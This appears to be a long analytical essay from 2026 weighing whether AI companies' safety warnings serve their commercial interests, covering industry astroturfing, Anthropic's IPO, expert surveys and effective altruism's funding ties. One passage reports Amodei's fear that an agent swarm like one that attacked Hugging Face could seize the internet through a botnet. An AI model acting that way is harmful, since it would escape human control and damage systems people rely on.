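- Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that doesn't reveal its donors
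- Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy
- the White House
- the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House and Innovation Council Action

Johnston thinks the charge of running a bought-and-paid-for campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston's method can't establish that there was a coordinated campaign. He searched for the attacks, so his sample can't show how common they were among all posts about AI that month. He also relied on AI tools for part of the work, and another researcher might have chosen different accounts or sorted the posts differently. The sudden rise in attacks is weak evidence too, because 170 million views would draw critics whether or not anyone organised them. Posts supporting Coxon presumably rose at the same time, and that wouldn't prove they were coordinated either.

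Some of his own findings count against the idea that a single organiser ran the campaign. Several of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few were on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who thinks fears about AI safety are industry hype. Stewartson and Andreessen Horowitz both think people shouldn't believe the warnings, but they would disagree about almost everything else.

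Johnston is also a party to the dispute. The Midas Project runs Model Republic, which published his analysis, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, among other groups, in 2025. This gives him a motive to find that the industry is behind the attacks on his allies. He may still be right, but his conclusion needs evidence beyond the posts he chose, such as payments, shared drafts or instructions to the accounts.

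### What the industry's campaigners had already done

Evidence of that sort exists for some earlier activity. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Tom's Hardware puts its size at $125 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it $25 million. Its sister non-profit, Build American AI, doesn't reveal its donors, according to Obsolete.

In the spring of 2026, a marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The agency also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who investigates such arrangements, and she described the campaign in WIRED. A staffer at the agency told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The influencers could have believed everything they said about China, so honest speakers on the industry's side may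 also have been serving a hidden sponsor.

Another case began in April, when a reporter called Michael Chen, from a website named The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, to ask for a written interview. Plagiarism Today reports that the questions were loaded and that the email contained the title of an article that supposedly hadn't been written yet. Calvin found no record of Chen and forwarded the email to Johnston.

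A detection tool identified the email as AI-generated, and the website's code contained a system for requesting quotes automatically. Johnston followed a chain of business relationships from the site to Leading the Future, as Tom's Hardware describes:

1. People had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and about half of the resulting engagement came from Patrick Hynes, the president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs.
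2. Novus lists the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory among its clients.
3. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

This chain alone would be little better as evidence than Wang's list of old jobs and shared funders. But Leading the Future then said that an outside vendor had apparently used the site without its knowledge, and that it had ended its relationship with the vendor. Obsolete doubts that the group didn't know. Either way, the admission is stronger evidence than the chain because it confirms that someone working for the group had used the site.

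Lorenz and Johnston later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The "John Doomer" account posted an image of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI and boasted of trying to sabotage data centres. If Build American AI was behind both accounts, it was inventing an extremist for its own side to condemn. That would be a manufacture claim against the accusers, and much more serious than the claim that a publicist arranged Coxon's interviews.

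OpenAI denies any part in this, saying that it has given neither group money or other support and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity. But WIRED, as quoted by Obsolete, reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane said he was no longer involved in its daily work. In June Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist, and OpenAI again denied it. Payment records could settle the question, but Build American AI has not published a list of its donors.

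All of these activities became public before Coxon resigned. They show that people working for the industry's political groups had paid for messages and hidden their source, so it is reasonable to ask whether they did so again in September. Johnston's analysis doesn't identify a payment for any of the posts about Coxon or METR.

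## Whether the AI companies' own warnings are a plot to profit

Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive said he mostly agreed. Many commentators took this as a sign that the companies want people to be frightened. They say that executives spread fear of AI because it is profitable, and that honest safety researchers repeat it without noticing who benefits.

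### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's share sale

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. In it, he gives two reasons for slowing AI development. He writes that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems are helping to build their successors. He also fears that in six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

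Besides the outside evaluators, whom Anthropic agreed to admit at once, he proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all lead rival companies, agreed with him within hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Musk said two days later that when so many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them", as Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*

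Amodei was warning the public about AI while his company, Anthropic, was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, and it closed that day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

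But employees of the leading companies had already proposed a slower pace in July, in the open letter from which he took the phrase "pacing the frontier". On 4 September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. The timing of his essay fits the coming share sale, but it also fits a summer when others were already asking for the same thing.

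### What each motive predicts

Critics suspected the companies of advertising, distraction and regulatory capture, and often of all three at once. Each motive would leave different traces.

The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues that the warnings serve as advertising, because stories about "rogue" AI agents bring press coverage and impress potential investors (Marx, 2026, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*). If Anthropic warns people in order to advertise, it should do so most eagerly when addressing customers and investors. Its share prospectus is a good place to check, since investors can sue a company that misleads them there. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who took Encode's side over OpenAI's subpoenas, found that Anthropic's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #192*).

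The prospectus still contained a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes an amended version in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz called this a highly scary thing for a company to tell investors. An investor could also read it as news that Anthropic was about to pull further ahead, so it's impossible to tell from the sentence which effect the company wanted. The share price rose 17% on the first day and fell below the offer price within a week, but nobody can say how much fear of AI contributed to either movement.

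A company that wanted to distract people from the ordinary harms its products cause would avoid mentioning them. But Amodei's essay lists cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption beside the loss of control, and Trent notes that in the same few days Anthropic published a report on people misusing its Claude models for fraud and surveillance. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains instead that the press's obsession with doomsday hides the failure of American regulators. He may be right about the press, but editors can choose the more exciting story without a company's help.

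*Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (Ahmadzai, 2026) accuses corporations of regulatory capture, saying they are "orchestrating a panic" to invite rules that protect existing power. A company that wanted rules to burden its smaller competitors would court the officials who write them. In a less familiar form of capture, companies would ask for rules that bind themselves. The biggest AI companies are in a race in which each must keep outspending the others, and a law that slowed them all at once could save them all money. *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026) describes this theory, in which the companies want the government to stop a race they can't leave.

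### Experts outside the companies

In October, Alexander called all of these suspicions "clearly false." He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be stupid.

Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is the 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. The leader of the survey series writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she also ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The researchers, mostly academics, had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10% or more. Alexander adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

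The answers had been lower a year earlier. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 2023 survey's results for a question with the same wording, which 1,321 people answered. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Either researchers became more worried within a year or the two groups of respondents differed.

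The question also combines two outcomes, so a researcher who expects people to survive but lose power gives the same kind of answer as one who expects them to die. People can also decline to take part, which could skew the results, although the 2023 organisers found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Before a Harvard event on existential risk began, its audience gave an average answer of 50.5% to a similar question, which shows how much selection can matter.

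It is also unclear how much thought went into the numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Some respondents may have given a hunch about a field related to their own.

Even so, the survey makes it hard to argue that only people with a financial stake are worried. It can't support Alexander's stronger claim, that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked there, because he gives no separate figure for company employees. It also doesn't show that the academics reached their opinions independently. They read the companies' papers and send their students to work there, and by 2024 they had heard more than a year of prominent warnings from executives. But people who build such systems themselves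 are hard to persuade with exaggerated marketing.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saying that neither was affiliated with a major AI company. He is wrong about Hinton, who worked for Google until 2023, as Alexander himself says a few lines earlier. Bengio, a university professor, is the better example.

### Employees who left at a cost

Other employees had left the companies and warned about AI before Coxon did. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him shares worth $2 million. He then founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit that researches how to make AI behave as intended. He later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

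Kokotajlo's case counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted its staff to frighten the public. The promise would have stopped him from criticising the company, and a company that profits from alarm has little reason to pay for silence. A critic could answer that OpenAI likes vague talk about powerful AI but dislikes specific complaints about its own conduct. That may be so, but then Kokotajlo's complaints aren't the kind OpenAI is supposed to be using.

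Alexander says there are dozens of similar cases. He doesn't say how many people left the same companies without these fears, and they would rarely make the news. The departures are good evidence that some well-informed people hold these fears sincerely, but weaker evidence of how common the fears are among former staff.

### What Amodei said before he had a company

Of the companies' leaders, Alexander gives the most detailed evidence about Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei took part in a conversation about AI safety strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the danger of superintelligence. The transcript is 62 pages long. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

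By July 2017 he was working at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. He told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of himself and Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety to be first. He said more organisations would join in once they saw how powerful AI was, and asked, "Can we make them cooperate as well?"

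The same year, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, Hedley suggested in a presentation to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI labs might eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's 2026 plan has much in common with Hedley's presentation, as does the employees' letter of July 2026, which Hedley's current organisation helped to arrange.

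This history rules out the idea that Amodei invented his fear to sell shares in 2026. But he could have held it sincerely for thirteen years and still have chosen to express it when that suited his company.

Alexander also overstates the record when he says that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Amodei was already worried about an arms race then, but his call to slow down is new. In the September essay he writes that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He says that current models are worth studying and that the extra time would be useful. This is a plausible reason for him to change his mind, but a transcript from 2013 can't confirm that it was the reason.

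Amodei (2026) concedes part of the benefit claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He hopes this will push competitors to copy the practices, and he says something similar sometimes happens with customers. He calls this process a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works better if Anthropic is the leading company. On this theory, beating competitors is part of making AI safe. Amodei may well believe the theory, but a colleague who cared only about revenue would have no reason to object to it.

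### Whether the plot would be a sensible one

Alexander's last reason is that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". The evidence for this is good in the case of the capture theory. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a sophisticated capture strategy, and the article *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* remarked that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't antagonise the government.

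On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration barred Anthropic from government contracts and labelled it a danger to the nation's supply chain, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The company had refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or for weapons that operate without human control. OpenAI quickly offered to do the work instead. If Anthropic was issuing warnings to win the government's favour, it had little success.

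But the quarrel was about surveillance and weapons, not extinction. Anthropic's willingness to lose a large customer over a principle is some evidence about its character, but much weaker evidence about why it warns people. Companies also sometimes adopt bad strategies, so the warnings could be a plot to profit even if the plot would be foolish.

Using the warnings as advertising is a less foolish plan, given how many shares investors bought two months after the essay. But warnings that help one company can hurt its suppliers, because AI companies would need fewer new chips if they slowed down. Doctorow writes that once Nvidia's best customers began calling for a slowdown, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, started saying that his chips were for running ordinary cloud software. A plot by the whole AI industry would have to include Nvidia, which sells it most of its chips, and Huang was contradicting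 the story.

### The critics' case without a conspiracy

Doctorow reports that the computer scientist Cal Newport reviewed what AI executives have said and done over many years and concluded that they believe their own warnings. Doctorow accepts that some do, but argues that they share boardrooms with cynics, who spread the same warnings to persuade employers that modestly useful software can replace their workers. "Each group thinks they're using the other one", he writes, and he thinks both are right up to a point.

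If so, the evidence Alexander has collected about Amodei doesn't tell us about the colleague who decides which alarming result gets a press release. Doctorow doesn't name such a colleague or cite any document. Hedley's memory of Brockman comes closest to an example, since it describes a meeting that included both a man with a warning and a man who wanted to win. But in Hedley's account, Brockman saw no commercial use for the warning.

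Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, thinks that AI executives and the people who warn against them share an almost religious belief that superintelligence is coming. He argues that this belief leads both groups to favour rules that would leave AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly", so his argument does not depend on either group being cynical. He also argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would prevent the public from understanding AI and from building tools to defend itself.

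His example is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios about the near future. In the happier one, the American government forces all AI labs to consolidate under the president's control, and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. Kokotajlo and Alexander helped write it, so Alexander isn't a neutral judge of this dispute. They wrote it as a forecast, though, so it doesn't necessarily describe what they want.

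In Petti's account nobody is a useful idiot, because the executives and the researchers share the same opinion and neither group is deceiving the other. He claims that the warnings benefit the companies and that they are false, and the first claim depends partly on the second. If superintelligence is a fantasy, a monopoly created to contain it only does harm. If it is a real danger, people could reasonably accept fewer competitors in exchange for more control, though they would still need a way to hold the remaining companies to account. His point about shared beliefs also weakens Alexander's use of outside experts, because agreement between two groups is weaker evidence if they learned their assumptions from the same books than if they reached them separately.

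Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, and he calls the present situation a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he objects to letting the company that is winning the race help decide how fast everyone may develop AI. His objection doesn't depend on Amodei's sincerity either. Legum calls Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and says he saw no substantive sign of Anthropic reining in its own development.

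The details of the companies' proposals give this criticism some support. In June 2026 OpenAI published a framework for regulating advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework described preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws, far more fully than it described how to measure danger or who would do the testing. Preemption would free OpenAI from state laws, while the measurement and testing provisions would restrain it. Under Bruce Yandle's theory, this is the sort of detail in which to look for profiteers.

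Anthropic's treatment of its evaluators was mixed. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* that in October both companies told the British Parliament that voluntary pledges were not enough, while Reuters reported that both had sought control over what their evaluators could publish. Two days later Linford (2026) described in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* how Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access and kept no right to veto what they publish. The bad publicity may have changed Anthropic's mind, or the company may have already agreed to those terms. Either way, it gave up a power that would have been useful to a company only pretending to accept oversight.

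### The November proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's second essay, in November, turned his plan into an outline for legislation. It would require the leading companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing, and accept evaluators inside each company. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

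The proposals bind the largest companies, including Anthropic, and both sides can use this fact. Amodei's supporters can say that a company seeking protection from small rivals would have written rules to catch those rivals. Sacks's supporters can say that Anthropic already does much of what the plan requires, and that its competitors would have to catch up, as they did under SB 53. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) devotes a section to the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. Sacks's supporters can add that companies wanting relief from an expensive race would ask for a law that binds all of them.

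Amodei gave the critics some support in September when he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He added that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law forbids many agreements between rivals. In most industries, an agreement among market leaders to develop their products more slowly would look like a cartel. Such an agreement might be justified in AI, but only if the danger is real.

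Whether a limit on AI protects the leading company depends on how the limit works. Suppose that one company's best model scores 100 on some test of ability and a rival's scores 90. If the law sets a ceiling of 110, the rival can catch up. If the law instead lets every company improve by at most 5 points a quarter, the leader can keep its 10-point lead for as long as the law lasts. A leader looking for protection would want the second rule. Amodei's waiting period could preserve the leaders' advantage or let rivals catch up, depending on whether it applies to every large developer or only to those at the front.

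The government's power to block training is harder to explain as regulatory capture. Anthropic would be giving that power to an administration that had banned it from federal contracts nine months earlier. Anthropic had also just told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress, so a limit on AI that builds AI could restrain Anthropic first.

The companies don't yet agree on what to limit. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He published Anthropic's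 figures and offered to collaborate. Each company may prefer the measure on which its models score better. Outside researchers could check this by scoring both companies' models on both measures.

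## Safety advocates who say their field has served the AI companies

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics share its stated fear of AI. The day before the company sold its shares, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, criticising the risks Anthropic was taking. The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center's own newsletter. On the day of the sale, more than 100 people, including Jacob Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", as quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

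Some of these critics also blame their own field. They say well-meaning safety researchers gave the AI companies founders, investors, staff, useful techniques and a good reputation. If so, the companies benefited from the researchers, and any company that deliberately sought this help also used them. The claim is compatible with AI being dangerous, and the help is more troubling if it is. The claim is also easier to check than most in this dispute, because investments, jobs and products have dates.

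### How the warnings drew founders and money

The fullest historical version is Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *Failed Strategy*, which Palladium published in January 2025. Unlike the other critics, he sees no reason to think superintelligence is near. He argues that the people he calls doomers "have caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent", because someone who comes to believe that superintelligence is possible and immensely powerful may try to build it first instead of trying to stop it. Landau-Taylor says he raised this in 2013 with two leaders of the Rationalists, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. By his account, both agreed that their campaign might speed AI up, and neither explained why the campaign's benefits would outweigh that.

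His first example is DeepMind, founded in London in 2010. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met one of DeepMind's founders at an institute event. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who became a major donor to AI safety, also invested early. So the movement helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took human-level AI seriously. But the founders were already looking for money to build such a system, so these investments don't show that the warnings gave them the idea.

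The evidence that safety advocates' ideas influenced a company's founding is stronger for OpenAI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety connected with a January 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and by December they were among OpenAI's founders. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have enjoyed crediting Yudkowsky, who wanted OpenAI shut down, but he was in a position to know. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, OpenAI's founding was also partly motivated by *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of AI.

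Landau-Taylor is slightly wrong about the donors. He describes FLI as funded by Open Philanthropy, but that foundation's first grant to FLI came in August 2015, after the conference, and was much smaller than Musk's $10 million. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when the company was more than a year old. In return, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Helen Toner, who succeeded him, took part in the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Altman returned within days, so the influence that came with the grant didn't last.

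Anthropic depended on the movement most. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Nolan reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. The table compares each company's funding from people or foundations close to that community with its funding from elsewhere.

| Company | Money from donors close to the safety movement | Money from elsewhere |
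|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Early investments by Thiel and Tallinn | Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly for over $500 million |
| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Pledges of $1 billion at its founding in 2015; $1 billion from Microsoft, 2019 |
| Anthropic | $124 million round led by Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz taking part, 2021; $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, 2022 | Up to $4 billion promised by Amazon, 2023 |

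The movement's money was early in two of the three cases. If it was decisive anywhere, it was at Anthropic, and even there, people who had built GPT-3 could probably have raised money from ordinary venture capitalists. It is harder to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of the movement, since there is no way to test how the 2010s would have gone without Yudkowsky. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from researchers at Google in 2017, and Google would have had good reason to develop it even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

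Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says there is at least some evidence that early investors thought Anthropic had committed to not building models more capable than anyone else's. It now builds such models. He thinks the company's reluctance was genuine, because it made sacrifices to hold back, and that giving up a sincere intention is different from breaking a promise. But he finds it plausible that the impression of a commitment won Anthropic credibility with people who cared about safety. Letters and presentations from 2021 would show what Anthropic told these investors.

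Recruitment may have mattered more than money. According to Palladium, effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at their conferences from 2015, but did not begin to criticise the labs publicly until 2022. Landau-Taylor says this recruiting supplied "a substantial fraction" of the labs' top research talent, but he gives no count.

He predicted the same would happen with governments. If the American government became convinced that AI is supremely powerful, he wrote, it would develop AI for the military, and the worried researchers would go to work in military labs. Some of this has happened. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reports that the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's technology in its war on Iran. But warnings about extinction may not be the reason, since armed forces buy useful software anyway, and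 by then President Trump was calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

### Safety methods that made products sell

Safety researchers also gave the companies one of their most valuable techniques. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI towards goals that are hard to write down as rules. People watch two attempts at a task and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns from these choices to give higher scores to the attempts people prefer. The AI then practises to raise its score. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip.

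Christiano and his colleagues wanted AI that does what people intend, which is also what customers want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained with their method to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method. A company interested only in profit would gladly have paid for this research.

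Christiano answered the criticism in a 2023 essay, arguing that companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, and that holding the method back would only have made later progress more sudden. The first point is plausible, since firms can also train a model on examples of good answers. But critics who want to slow AI down care about a delay of even a year or two. Carlsmith thinks some people in the field have been too wary of safety work that might speed AI up, though he sees arguments on both sides. He also accepts that Anthropic's researchers have accelerated AI's capabilities, and mentions Amodei's work on the early GPT models.

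Critics inside the field call a related problem "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. According to Palladium, some advocates apply the word to laws that require models to meet safety benchmarks, because passing such a test suggests that present techniques are good enough. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, uses the word more narrowly to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The paper's senior author was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

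The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into a single number, with weights chosen to best capture the differences between models. This number accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in scores. They used it to rank the models by general ability, then measured how closely that ranking agreed with the models' ranking on each safety test.

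The measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, five hypothetical models might rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in general ability. If they rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a safety test, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9, so the test mostly measures general ability. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 0.3, which suggests that the test measures something else.

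Many of the real safety tests correlated strongly with general ability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. A company could therefore build a bigger model, do no safety work and announce that the model had become more truthful. Other tests, including some on bias, were largely independent of ability. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they had more of that knowledge. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who proposes a safety test should report its correlation with general ability.

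A test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, whatever the cause. Companies may also train their most capable models most carefully, which would raise the correlation even if the careful training improved the scores. The paper is more useful as a guide to where safety researchers are needed. If scores on a test rise whenever models grow, the companies will improve them anyway, and a donor who pays for that work is probably subsidising product development.

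### Williams on the ties between effective altruism and the industry

On the day of Anthropic's share sale, the magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). Williams argues that effective altruism, the movement behind much of the AI safety field's funding, has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead.

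Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023, according to its *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic two years earlier, and he has since gone to work there. Palladium overstates these ties when it says the couple's household "controls" Anthropic, since Amodei is one of seven founders. But for two years Karnofsky helped decide which critics of AI companies got grants while he was married to Anthropic's president.

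At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's IPO, a 0.1% stake was worth $1.5 billion, about as much as the movement's four biggest donors had spent on AI risk, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt's count. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the IPO created billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists or sympathetic to them.

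Many of them plan to give the money away, but they still have a conflict of interest. In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee said the company matches donations of shares. It adds three dollars for each dollar given by fairly early employees, on up to half of their shares, and one dollar for later employees, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares who donates half of them therefore sends $20 million to charity. If the share price falls by half before the gift, the charity gets $10 million. A group that buys malaria nets and expects such a donation would have a reason to hope that nobody slows Anthropic down, even if none of its staff own shares.

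Williams's title goes further and says the movement is too closely tied to the industry to stop it. Some of the evidence is against that. The Center for AI Safety received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023 but still led the statement against a company in which Moskovitz had invested. Coxon reportedly had a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation too. These may be exceptions, and a foundation's influence would be easier to see in the projects it turned down. A researcher could compare how often the movement's funders support groups that want to ban superintelligence and groups that want to work with the companies.

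The two kinds of group want different things. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, describes one camp that tends to support voluntary commitments by companies and another that wants binding standards like those for medicines. If the first camp is wrong, its members are lending their reputation to promises that companies can drop. Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because it also asks for legislation. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft of Anthropic's proposed bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

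Williams's complaint about handing the future to AI is about what people value, regardless of what they own. In the same magazine, Hendrycks accused utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs and being willing to risk human extinction for it. Someone who wanted that would be a willing partner of the companies rather than an unwitting tool. Most safety researchers say they want the opposite, and a job or shareholding can't show otherwise.

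### The case for working inside the companies

Carlsmith gives the most candid defence of the people these critics have in mind. He joined Anthropic to help write the document describing how its Claude models should behave. He thinks the technology such companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thinks no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan. One reader commented that his post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

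Carlsmith took the job anyway because he thought it might be the best way for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well. A leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds, set an example to competitors and support good regulation. Carlsmith thinks these benefits probably outweigh the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that even if the company does more harm than good, a particular person's work there can still be worth doing. In *Career update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives a similar reason for joining. He writes that he could have more effect in the near term at a company that trains large models, even though he had potential funders for a non-profit of his own.

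Critics reply that people who want to restrain AI companies should do it from outside, where the companies can't fire them. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but says the extra time it provides is useful only if someone learns how to make AI safe. This is a good answer to the demand that nobody work at Anthropic, but a weaker one to the complaint that too many people do. He accepts that Anthropic is attracting a worrying share of the field's talent, and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it.

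He has also considered how the job might affect his judgement and what he says in public. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects some pressure from colleagues, and he recognises that outsiders may take his presence as an endorsement. He wrote the post partly to show them how limited the endorsement was. Few people will read a long post with 25 footnotes before deciding whether to trust the company, so his presence probably still helps Anthropic's reputation.

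In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on money. One asked why someone who might have to judge a model unsafe would accept shares that could lose value as a result. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and that he would accept the shares for now, mentioning donations but also his family and his own freedom. Another Anthropic employee said that the shares hardly affected his decisions, and a third commenter answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Someone else worried about how outsiders would react, because "they just say that superintelligence might cause extinction because that's good for business" had become a very common view. An employee without shares would at least be harder to dismiss that way.

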